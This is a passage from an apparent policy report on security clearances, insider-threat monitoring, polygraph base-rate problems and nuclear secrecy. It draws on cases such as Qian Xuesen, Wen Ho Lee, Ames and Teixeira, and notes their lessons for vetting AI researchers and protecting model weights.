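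In 1950 the US government withdrew Qian Xuesen's clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. Unable to continue much of his research, he prepared to go to China, but officials stopped him and seized his papers. Qi's *Qian Xuesen* says he was detained for more than ten days at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles, and that for the next five years the government both ordered his deportation and prevented him from leaving. Officials thought he was too dangerous to employ but knew too much to be allowed to leave, and they expected his knowledge to become less useful with time. His Caltech colleagues protested that he was innocent, and Persian Heritage's *Qian Xuesen* cites the historian Zuoyue Wang, who found no evidence that Qian had spied for China.

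Eisenhower let Qian go in 1955 as part of an exchange for American airmen captured in the Korean War. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said the talks had been worthwhile just for getting Qian back, according to UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024). The Nuclear Museum quotes Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, calling Qian's forced departure "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Within about a year of leaving, Qian was the founding director of the institute that ran China's missile research, and he later led the development of the Dongfeng ballistic missiles.

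The timing supports a more modest claim than the common one that the United States created its own rival by deporting Qian. According to SpaceTech Asia, Mao Zedong had already announced a nuclear program in 1955 that would need missiles, so the decision to build them did not depend on Qian. The Soviet Union then supplied technology and training, and China's first ballistic missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2. Other scientists, many of whom had trained abroad and gone home by choice, designed the atomic bomb that China tested in 1964, though The Week's *Qian Xuesen* quotes an obituary that credits it partly to Qian's work.

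American officials later exaggerated what Qian had taken with him. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing stated that he had worked on the Titan missile and carried its technology to China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tsien Hsue Shen and the Secret* reports that this was impossible, because the government signed the first Titan development contract in October 1955, after he had sailed.

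Qian probably contributed most by organizing a new field. Very few people in China understood rockets, and he spent much of his time teaching the basics. This teaching became more important after Soviet advisers left in 1960 and Chinese engineers had to design missiles themselves. A five-year delay could make his knowledge of particular American projects obsolete, but not his ability to train engineers. By forcing him out, the United States therefore probably sped up a program that China would have built in any case, though by how much is unknown. Qian might have gone home anyway, since his father lived there, but his citizenship application suggests that in 1949 he meant to stay in the United States.

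### Wen Ho Lee and the missing tapes

Lee was born in Taiwan, became an American citizen in 1974 and wrote computer codes at Los Alamos that simulated nuclear explosions. In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document with details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. Investigators looking for the source soon concentrated on Lee. He had visited China twice in the 1980s, and in 1982 the FBI had recorded him calling a scientist it suspected of espionage. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999, two days after The New York Times reported a theft of warhead secrets from the laboratory.

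Investigators never showed that Lee had given China the W88 data, but they found another serious breach when they searched his computer files. In 1993 and 1994 he had moved files from the laboratory's secure network to an open one, then copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The files included the source code of weapons design programs and data needed to run them. Seven of the ten tapes were missing. Lee said he had wanted backups in case of a computer failure and had thrown the tapes away, but the FBI searched a landfill and did not find them.

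In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, 39 under the Atomic Energy Act and 20 under the Espionage Act. The Atomic Energy Act counts carried possible life sentences, but only if prosecutors could prove harmful intent. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had given the files to anyone. One of their theories was that he wanted to impress possible employers abroad.

Lee spent 278 days in jail before trial, most of them in solitary confinement, and was shackled when he left his cell. The government argued that, if released, he might pass on the location of the tapes. Its case for holding him weakened in August 2000, when the lead FBI agent admitted that he had given inaccurate testimony suggesting that Lee had deceived a colleague. On September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. He was sentenced to time served, and the government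 dropped the other 58 counts.

Judge James Parker apologized to Lee for the unfair way the executive branch had held him, and said the officials responsible had embarrassed the whole country. Parker himself had denied Lee bail in December, and he said prosecutors had misled him.

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said officials had singled Lee out because he was ethnically Chinese. A Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows rejected the charge of racial bias but found that investigators had settled on Lee too early and neglected other possible sources of the leak. If the W88 data came from someone else, the focus on Lee also harmed security by giving that person more time to avoid detection.

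Lee deserved to lose his clearance because he copied weapons codes onto unsecured tapes, whatever his motive. But it was unjust to suspect him of espionage on the basis of that breach and to hold him for months in harsh confinement. Some Asian American academic groups responded by urging scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, which still needed their skills.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of research. Under the initiative, prosecutors also charged university scientists with failing to disclose Chinese funding or appointments, often in cases that involved no secrets. A 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted. One defendant, the MIT engineer Gang Chen,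 spent a year under indictment before prosecutors dropped his case in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said it had created a harmful perception of bias, though he had found no evidence that prejudice motivated the cases.

The best-known study of the initiative's effects is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues. They used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. According to a Stanford summary of the research, departures increased by 75 percent after the initiative began, and about two thirds of those who left went to China. Departures were already rising before then, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs, so the initiative cannot explain the whole rise.

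Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 university scientists of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants said they now avoided applying for them. The most upset scientists may have been the most likely to respond, and many who thought about leaving may never do so. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend American doctoral programs as tensions rose between 2016 and 2019.

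These researchers mostly did open academic work, so the studies do not measure how many people refused jobs that required clearances. A scientist who avoids an ordinary federal grant for fear of investigation would presumably be more reluctant to answer clearance questions about relatives in China. But nobody has good figures on this, because people who never apply leave no record.

### Resolving doubt against the applicant

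Security officials answer that access is a privilege and that losing it is not a punishment. The Atomic Energy Commission majority stressed that disloyalty was only one reason to refuse Oppenheimer. TIME reported that the Gray board refused him because of "reasonable doubts." Commissioner Eugene Zuckert added in his own opinion that a combination of disturbing incidents could exceed the acceptable level of risk. Klaus Fuchs's espionage had given officials good reason to think this way.

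Their argument depends on the relative size of the possible losses. Let p be the chance that a person will betray a secret, L the damage if that happens and V the value of the person's work. Clearing the person makes sense when V is greater than p × L. If the damage would be a thousand times the value of the work, officials should refuse anyone whose chance of betrayal exceeds one in a thousand, which can justify refusing many loyal people. But current rules tell judges to ignore V, and a rule that also resolves every doubt against the applicant doesn't make clear when a doubt is too small to matter.

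Smyth accepted that officials had to balance these losses, and warned that excluding a person of great talent could weaken the country. Qian's case shows that a refused scientist may also take valuable skills to a rival. Officials would then have to weigh the risk of keeping the scientist against both the lost work and the rival's gain. This comparison helps only if they estimate p honestly, and the officials in Oppenheimer's case had reasons not to, because they disagreed with him on policy and feared McCarthy.

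### Clearances as a political weapon

President Donald Trump has withdrawn clearances from opponents much more openly. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked the clearances of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. He accused them of using their intelligence credentials to influence an election. In March he rescinded access for Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, saying only that their access was no longer in the national interest. Some of these people no longer used classified information, but others needed a clearance for their work.

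In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused the group of politicizing or leaking intelligence, or of violating professional standards, but published no evidence against each person. One of them was Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on artificial intelligence. The New York Times reported that the agency's acting director had tried to save him. Nguyen lost his clearance over a broad accusation against a group, whereas Nichols had been obliged to set out the accusations against Oppenheimer in detail.

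Trump also used clearances against private employers. In an April 2025 memorandum, he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had said the 2020 election was secure. Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office to censor speech. He also ordered the suspension of clearances at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected little effect on its business. Krebs resigned from the company within days. Such an order would have been more disruptive to an AI company whose researchers all needed clearances.

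Law firms did better in court. Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him, citing dishonest conduct and threats to national security. Four firms sued, and in May and June 2025 four federal judges in Washington ruled in their favor, finding that the orders punished the firms for their clients and speech. The government appealed.

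Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers, won an injunction in December 2025 after Trump revoked his clearance in the March memorandum. Judge Amir Ali distinguished the case from *Egan*, which protects officials' predictions about whether a particular person can be trusted with secrets. In his view, the government had made no individual assessment of Zaid and was punishing him for representing its opponents. Ali left agencies free to revoke the clearance for other reasons through their normal process of individual review.

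## Continuous evaluation of cleared staff

Continuous evaluation means checking cleared people for as long as they keep their access, because some become risks years after they are hired. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. For decades, continuous evaluation mostly meant repeating the investigation every few years. Since 2018, the federal government has been replacing these repeat investigations with automated searches of official records. Some people who handle nuclear weapons also undergo medical and psychological reviews every year.

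### Repeat investigations and duties to report

Under the older system, an engineer with a Q clearance completed her questionnaire again about every five years, and investigators repeated many of their record checks and interviews. For Secret clearances, the interval was about ten years. If a problem is equally likely to begin at any point between investigations, it continues for half the interval on average before the next one starts, which is two and a half years for a Q clearance and five years for a Secret clearance.

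Backlogs lengthened the wait. The number of unfinished cases peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, according to *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026). At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a member recalled that a Top Secret clearance had once taken about two years on average.

Between investigations, officials depended on cleared people to report themselves and each other, and the rules still require these reports. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) reminds contractors that they and their cleared employees must report any adverse information that could affect someone's eligibility. Each contractor must also appoint a senior official to run an insider threat program, and train its cleared staff every year to recognize warning signs. Colleagues can notice things that don't appear in any database, such as sudden wealth or an interest in other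 people's work. But they may not report them, because they like the person or worry about ruining a career over a misunderstanding.

### The Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy supervises some Q-cleared staff much more closely than others, because their mistakes or malice could cause a nuclear explosion or the loss of bomb material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (Title 10, Part 712) requires a separate certification for anyone who works with, guards or transports nuclear explosives. It also covers people who have access to Category I special nuclear material (the quantities and forms most useful for a bomb) or who know of weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. Managers can nominate other jobs, but they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would be enough. A theorist who calculates weapon designs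 but never goes near a weapon could therefore hold a Q clearance without entering the program.

Certification lasts at most twelve months. To renew it, the employee needs favorable reviews from a supervisor, a doctor, a manager and a security specialist. A psychologist interviews her every year and gives her a written test at the start and every third year after that. She must report any condition that requires medication or treatment, and see the program's medical staff before returning to work after five or more consecutive days of sick leave.

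She also takes unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and must appear within two hours of being notified. If she refuses a drug test, her supervisor must remove her from her duties immediately. If her breath alcohol reading is 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual American limit for drivers, she is sent home for 24 hours. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work.

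The program relies heavily on the supervisor's judgment. The rule lists behavior that should cause concern, including arrests, deceit and repeated financial irresponsibility, but also moodiness and "the appearance of being under unusual stress". A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must stop that person's work at once, block even escorted access to the areas where bomb material is kept, and notify the program's management within 24 hours.

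This removal is temporary, and it is neither a finding that the employee is unfit nor, by itself, a reason to cut her pay, so a supervisor can act on a suspicion that may prove wrong without doing her serious harm. She still has a reason to hide depression or heavy drinking, because officials may later revoke her certification. At a hearing she would have to show that the revocation was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justified taking her back. The judge may not consider evidence that she has recovered since the decision, and must resolve any doubt against her.

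Most of these checks test for impairment, so a spy with no health, alcohol or attendance problems could pass them for years. The Department of Energy also scheduled the program's rules, among others, to expire after five years unless it renews them.

### Automated record checks

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a government-wide reform, replaces repeat investigations with continuous vetting. Agencies enroll cleared staff in a service that regularly searches law enforcement and other records for their names. If a search finds a possible problem, the service issues an alert, and an official decides whether it matters and whether investigators should look further. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management, require agencies to evaluate these alerts and to deal immediately with any that suggest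 an imminent threat.

In February 2026, DCSA began extending an FBI service called Rap Back to more contractors (DCSA, 2026). The FBI keeps an employee's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if police later arrest someone with the same prints, so the agency does not have to wait for the employee to report the arrest.

Coverage has grown quickly. Aftergood (2021), in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*, reported that agencies had enrolled more than two million people, nearly half of everyone with a clearance. GAO's *Federal Workforce* cites the Performance Accountability Council as saying that all national security staff are now enrolled. The council put the share at 78 percent in spring 2026 for the whole vetted workforce, which includes many people without clearances. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, though people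 still update their questionnaires every five years. A Department of Energy official told NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, that her department now reinvestigates people only after an alert or other questionable information.

The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) puts the number of enrolled Energy Department staff at nearly 121,000. At the same rate, they would generate almost 1,400 alerts a quarter, and 30,000 AI researchers would generate about 340.

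Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. The department rated 92 percent of them low-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high-risk.

Automated searches take little labor, but people have to resolve the alerts they produce. DCSA's backlog of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Contractors complained in September that employees with open alerts could not move to new projects, and ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA had given contractors no reliable timeline for resolving the alerts. Officials sometimes cannot find the person concerned, who may have changed jobs.

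The computer system behind the reform is also years late. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) reports that the Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Overbaugh, who became DCSA's acting director in November 2025, told Congress that his predecessors' assurances had been "too rosy" and promised the full system by fiscal year 2028. Until then, cleared staff are enrolled in an intermediate version of continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk "Poor" in mid-2026 because of these delays.

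DCSA hopes artificial intelligence will help. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants it to make "little tiny decisions" and bring the results to a human. The "hours" in the title can describe only some cases or steps, because high-risk investigations were still taking months that spring. Simpler software already approves easy cases by fixed rules and made more than 102,000 favorable decisions in 2025.

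DCSA estimates that continuous vetting reveals problems three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The first figure is plausible, since a five-year interval between investigations would alone cause an average delay of two and a half years. The second looks high, because an average delay of seven years implies a fourteen-year interval, four years longer than the usual ten. Both figures are DCSA's estimates of its own program, and they concern problems that leave a record.

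### Polygraphs at the weapons laboratories

A spy who avoids arrest and debt will not trigger an alert, so some agencies also question their staff with a polygraph. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is lying. In August 1999, during the Wen Ho Lee scandal, the Energy Department proposed much wider use of the polygraph, to test employees and applicants for positions with access to its most sensitive secrets (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Congress made testing compulsory that October and raised the number of people covered to 13,000.

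Lee's own polygraph test should have made them cautious. Examiners working for the department concluded in December 1998 that he had passed, but FBI specialists who later studied the same charts disagreed.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science behind polygraph programs. The council's committee estimated the test's accuracy from 57 studies, most of them laboratory experiments in which some participants committed a mock crime and lied about it. Examiners in these studies detected lies at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The committee thought the results overstated how well the test works in practice, partly because volunteers in an experiment have little to lose.

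Screening is even harder because its questions are broader. An employee who is asked whether she took a particular file home yesterday knows the truthful answer. If an examiner asks whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, she may worry about a careless remark at dinner and react as strongly as a liar. Fear of a false accusation can produce the same bodily responses as guilt. The committee also found some laboratory evidence that people can learn to beat the test, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to teach its agents how.

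The Department of Energy's polygraph program eventually covered more than 20,000 people. The department cut that number to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Even in the Human Reliability Program, only people in designated positions now have to undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

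### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's strongest objection to polygraph screening was based on arithmetic. Its committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. Examiners can set a strict threshold and fail anyone with a moderately suspicious chart, or set a lenient one and fail only people with the strongest reactions.

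| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. Let b be the base rate, the share of employees who are spies. Let d be the share of spies who fail the test and f the share of innocent employees who fail it. Then b × d is the share of all employees who are spies and fail, and (1 − b) × f is the share who are innocent and fail. The chance that a person who fails is a spy is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

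P(spy | fail) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At the strict threshold, b is 0.001, d is 0.8 and f is about 0.16. The formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.005, so officials would have to investigate roughly 200 people for every spy among them. At the lenient threshold, d falls to 0.2 and f to about 0.004. About one in twenty people who fail is then a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access.

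The trouble comes mainly from the low base rate of spies. Suppose detectives give the strict test to 100 suspects in a theft, half of them guilty. Forty guilty suspects and eight innocent ones would fail, so 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty. The test is equally accurate among the 10,000 employees, but they include 999 innocent people for every spy, so far more innocent people than spies fail, even though a smaller share of the innocent do. If only one employee in 10,000 were a spy, about 2,000 innocent people would fail the strict test for each spy who did.

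Overall accuracy is misleading in such a population. The lenient test is right about more than 99.5 percent of employees, but passing everyone without a test would be right about 99.9 percent.

At least half of the people who fail the strict test would be real spies only if no more than eight of the 9,990 innocent employees failed it, which would mean cutting the false alarm rate from 16 percent to 0.08 percent. Doctors can often use an imperfect test to screen for rare diseases because they can follow it with a better one, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Officials can order a new background investigation of everyone who fails, but the spies among them have already passed at least one.

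The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees, and that a failed test should prompt further investigation but never a penalty by itself. The same arithmetic applies to any method of finding a few spies among thousands of AI researchers, including software that looks for unusual behavior.

### Insiders who passed and insiders who failed

Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar, and he said the money came from his wife's rich family in Colombia. A colleague reported his new wealth in 1989, but the CIA investigated his finances slowly, with long interruptions. Officers searching for a mole eventually noticed that he had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. His case counts against the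 polygraph but in favor of checking employees' finances, provided that somebody follows up.

Ana Montes is a harder case for any form of monitoring. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so there was no later change in her loyalty to detect. She passed a polygraph in 1994. She took no large payments, lived modestly and memorized documents instead of carrying them out. In 1996 a colleague reported a suspicion about her, and a security officer interviewed her but found too little to continue. He remembered her four years later, when he learned that the FBI was trying to identify a Cuban agent whose description matched hers. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

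Edward Snowden went through a reinvestigation in 2011, two years before he gave NSA documents to journalists. A government review later found it inadequate, according to the Wall Street Journal. Investigators had not properly checked his account of an earlier security violation, and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A more thorough investigation might have raised doubts, but there is no good evidence that he had decided to leak by then. The NSA did not detect his copying in time to stop it, and the public learned his name because he chose to reveal it.

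Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord in 2022. The Defense Department had announced the previous autumn that its entire cleared workforce was enrolled in continuous vetting, but automated searches of arrest and financial records could not reveal what he wrote to friends online. The Air Force inspector general found that supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence and had told him to stop looking at material unrelated to his job. The inspector general also found that some of them deliberately kept the full details from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet.

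Monitoring has had successes too. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, did badly on routine polygraphs late in 1995. Investigators then examined his bank accounts and foreign travel, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. In 2017 the NSA traced a leaked report to Reality Winner, a contractor, within a few days. It found from its records that six people had printed the document and that only Winner had used her work computer to email the news outlet that received it.

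The polygraph produced the first strong lead against Nicholson but wrongly reassured officials about Ames and Montes. These six cases are too few to establish an error rate. They are also not a fair sample, because they leave out spies who were never caught and employees who lost access, over gambling debts for example, before anyone offered to buy secrets from them.

### Deterrence, carelessness and damage

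Defenders of monitoring can concede most of this and still argue that it deters people from betraying secrets. The National Research Council's committee thought that polygraph screening probably had some deterrent effect, and that it led some people to confess to violations. The committee based this on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, which is weak support for a program covering thousands of people. Deterrence also depends on employees believing that the test works, whether or not it does. The committee warned that officials may come to share this belief and relax other precautions.

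There is better evidence that monitoring finds ordinary problems, such as debt and drunk driving. The Performance Accountability Council's count of actionable alerts includes only matters that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. An agency that learns of these problems early can help the employee or limit their access. But DCSA is still collecting data on how officials resolve the alerts, so the public cannot yet tell how many prevented harm. Very few people lose their clearances as a result of vetting. A Defense Department official told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

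Monitoring that fails to prevent a betrayal can still help end it sooner. The Air Force inspector general judged that Teixeira's leaks would probably have ended several months sooner if his colleagues had reported everything they knew. Montes spied for about sixteen years, and catching her even three years earlier would have kept a good deal of what she learned from Cuba.

Early detection helps much less if the worst loss happens at the start. In June 1985, about two months after his first contact with the Soviets, Ames handed over the names of most of the CIA's important Soviet agents in a single delivery. Catching him in 1988 instead of 1994 would still have been too late for many of them. Model weights can be stolen the same way, since a thief needs to copy the file only once. A rule that two people must approve any such copy, like the one the NSA adopted for high-risk tasks after Snowden,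 could prevent the theft without anyone having to know which employee is disloyal.

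## Nuclear secrecy in universities and private companies

The Department of Energy can test and monitor people at weapons laboratories because they accepted those conditions when they took the job. A graduate student on a federal fellowship has usually agreed to much less, and an engineer whose company funds its own research may have no agreement with the government at all. Officials have nevertheless tried to control nuclear knowledge in universities and companies since the late 1940s by putting conditions on grants, signing contracts that involved no payment, negotiating with foreign governments and suing a magazine.

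### The fellowship dispute of 1949

The Atomic Energy Commission paid to train young scientists. In 1948 it announced 44 research fellows at 24 institutions, with grants ranging from $1,600 for doctoral students to $3,000 for postdoctoral researchers, according to Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1948). The National Research Council chose fellows for their scientific promise, and the FBI investigated only those who needed access to Restricted Data.

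On May 12, 1949, Congressman W. Sterling Cole charged that one of the fellows, Hans Freistadt, was a Communist. Freistadt was a graduate student at the University of North Carolina whose research involved no secrets. The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position* (1949) reported that he admitted the charge before a congressional committee. Another congressman asked David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, whether he would keep a Communist in school at the government's expense, and Time reported that he answered, "I would."

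The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) describes how the National Research Council first defended its choice of Freistadt, then gave way under hostile publicity. Lilienthal had little immediate support from scientists and soon had to back down. He accepted a loyalty oath and a non-Communist affidavit for all fellows, including those doing open research. Freistadt lost both his fellowship and his part-time teaching job.

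Congress wanted the FBI to check the fellows as well. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney attached a rider to the Commission's funding bill that barred fellowships for anyone the Commission had reasonable grounds, after an FBI investigation, to believe disloyal. The Senate passed it by voice vote on August 2. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), Senator Claude Pepper warned that anyone who voted no could be accused of protecting Communists, and only Senator Glen Taylor recorded his opposition.

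The Federation of American Scientists lobbied against the rider and found that some senators wrongly thought the fellows could see atomic secrets. Others expected the fellows to move into secret work later, and thought it cheaper to investigate them before paying for their education. The largest group objected to spending public money on a disloyal person, and so treated a check that Congress had designed to protect information as a test of who deserved federal support.

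In *A Letter to Senator McMahon*, Oppenheimer (1949) cited a wartime estimate that at most 15 percent of scientists, even in the most relevant fields, would work in atomic energy programs. He noted that Frédéric Joliot, a Communist, had helped discover the artificial radioactive materials on which the main peaceful use of atomic energy then depended. He also doubted that investigating people at twenty could show whether they would be loyal at thirty. The case of Theodore Hall, the teenage spy at Los Alamos, supports this doubt.

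The Commission's scientific advisers conceded that without FBI checks, a secret Communist would occasionally win a fellowship. In a statement kept with a letter from Wilson (1950) to Dwight Eisenhower, then president of Columbia University, they said that such a fellow would see no secrets and would be fully investigated before doing any secret work. They expected checking every fellow to cost more than the few grants wasted on Communists.

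Leo Szilard objected even to the affidavit. In the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as Oppenheimer's letter, he argued that if it was reasonable to ask students to swear they were not Communists, it was just as reasonable to investigate them instead of taking their word. He expected the demand to spread to the planned National Science Foundation and then university faculty. He was partly right. In March 1950 the House voted to require FBI loyalty findings for the foundation's employees and scholars, although the final law kept only an oath and an affidavit for its fellows.

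The National Academy of Sciences, the council's parent body, called the checks "ill-advised" for fellows doing open work and nearly stopped running the program. It agreed to a reduced version for 1950–51. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950), the council would offer no new fellowships to doctoral students and would offer new postdoctoral fellowships only in fields where access to secret data was necessary or desirable. Existing fellows would also need an FBI investigation to renew.

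The collapse was brief. In February 1950 the Commission announced a new program for doctoral students, run by regional institutions and limited to subjects sufficiently related to atomic energy, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Institute Doings*. Physics Today's *AEC fellows for 1951-52* reported 343 fellows, 300 of them doctoral students. Congress could therefore impose vetting on open research without emptying the program, because students needed the money. The totals do not show whether the best students went elsewhere.

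### Private companies and Restricted Data

Under the born secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a company's nuclear findings could be Restricted Data even if the company paid for the research itself. Because the Commission did not fund this research, it had to find some other way to enforce secrecy.

The problem first arose with gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier atoms drift outward. A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than the huge diffusion plants at Oak Ridge. Around 1960, the most advanced work outside the Soviet Union was in West Germany and the Netherlands, where developers worked openly and hoped to sell reactor fuel. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that Brazil had already bought several machines. Commission officials planned to keep American centrifuge work secret,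 but they warned in a memorandum published by the Archive that this would achieve little if the Germans kept publishing. Private parties had done almost all the German work, so it was unclear whether even the German government could classify it.

The United States could only negotiate with other countries over centrifuge secrecy. Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands that began in 1960. The Atomic Energy Commission also paid the company Union Carbide to find out how hard the technology was to master. A team of no more than 15 people built a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months, according to an account cited by the National Security Archive. The Commission had more power at home, since companies needed its permits to see the government's data. In 1967 it made American firms stop developing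 centrifuges with their own money. But American clearance rules did not apply to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor and stole European centrifuge designs in the 1970s. Those designs later spread to Iran and North Korea.

KMS Fusion was an American company, so the Commission could act directly. Its chief scientist, the physicist Keith Brueckner, had returned from a 1968 conference in the Soviet Union convinced that lasers could compress pellets of hydrogen fuel until they fused. According to Scienceline (2015), the Commission was not interested, so he did theoretical work with Defense Department money and then turned to the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel. In October 1969 he told the government what he had found. Compressing a fusion pellet uses some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb, and the Commission treated the work as Restricted Data and halted it.

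After long negotiations, KMS was allowed to continue its research at its own expense under an unfunded contract. The Act's vetting rules applied through contracts, so by signing one, KMS accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. The Commission's *Laser Classification Panel* (1971) reported that KMS seemed content with this. Another laser researcher, Moshe Lubin, said that classification had somewhat curtailed the work he wanted to do.

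KMS got results despite the secrecy. In May 1974 it announced that it had observed what it believed were neutrons from fusion in laser-compressed pellets, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). But the company had more trouble staying independent, and by 1976 it was working under paid government contracts. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) credited it with several unique contributions to making fuel pellets.

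Brueckner and Siegel also wanted patents, which exposed them to another form of control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the Patent Office forbid an applicant from disclosing an invention, even if the government didn't fund it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that between 4,100 and 5,100 such orders were in force at any time during the previous two decades. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945.

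At Siegel's earlier company, Conductron, a patent secrecy order had remained in force long after it was needed. The company made classified radar-absorbing tiles, and by 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap that the Air Force expected to spend about $650,000 destroying. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September instead, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975.

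The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. USEC, an American enrichment company, licensed it in 1996, and the United States and Australia signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. In June 2001 the US Energy Secretary determined that parts of the technology were Restricted Data. The Energy Department could require USEC to protect this information, but the inventors worked in Sydney, so the department relied on Australia to protect it under Australian law. Silex had good commercial reasons to cooperate, because it needed American partners and eventually an American license to build a plant. A company that planned to publish its method or sell it elsewhere would have been much harder to control.

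### Three new physicists design a bomb

From May 1964 to April 1967, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how well secrecy still protected the design of a basic atomic bomb. The "Nth country" was whichever country might build one next. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reports that the laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

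According to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, the three physicists had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". They could use computers but could read only unclassified literature. If they wanted an experiment done, support staff also had to rely on openly available information. Even so, they needed Q clearances and worked inside the laboratory's fence, because any bomb design they produced would be Restricted Data. The laboratory kept them apart from its weapons designers so that they could not learn from the designers' reactions whether they were on the right track.

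The participants in the Nth Country Experiment chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which is harder to design than a gun-type weapon. The work took about three person-years. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes their account and a critique by two of the laboratory's scientists. The laboratory judged the design credible. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) cites interviews in which the participants said they had learned that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

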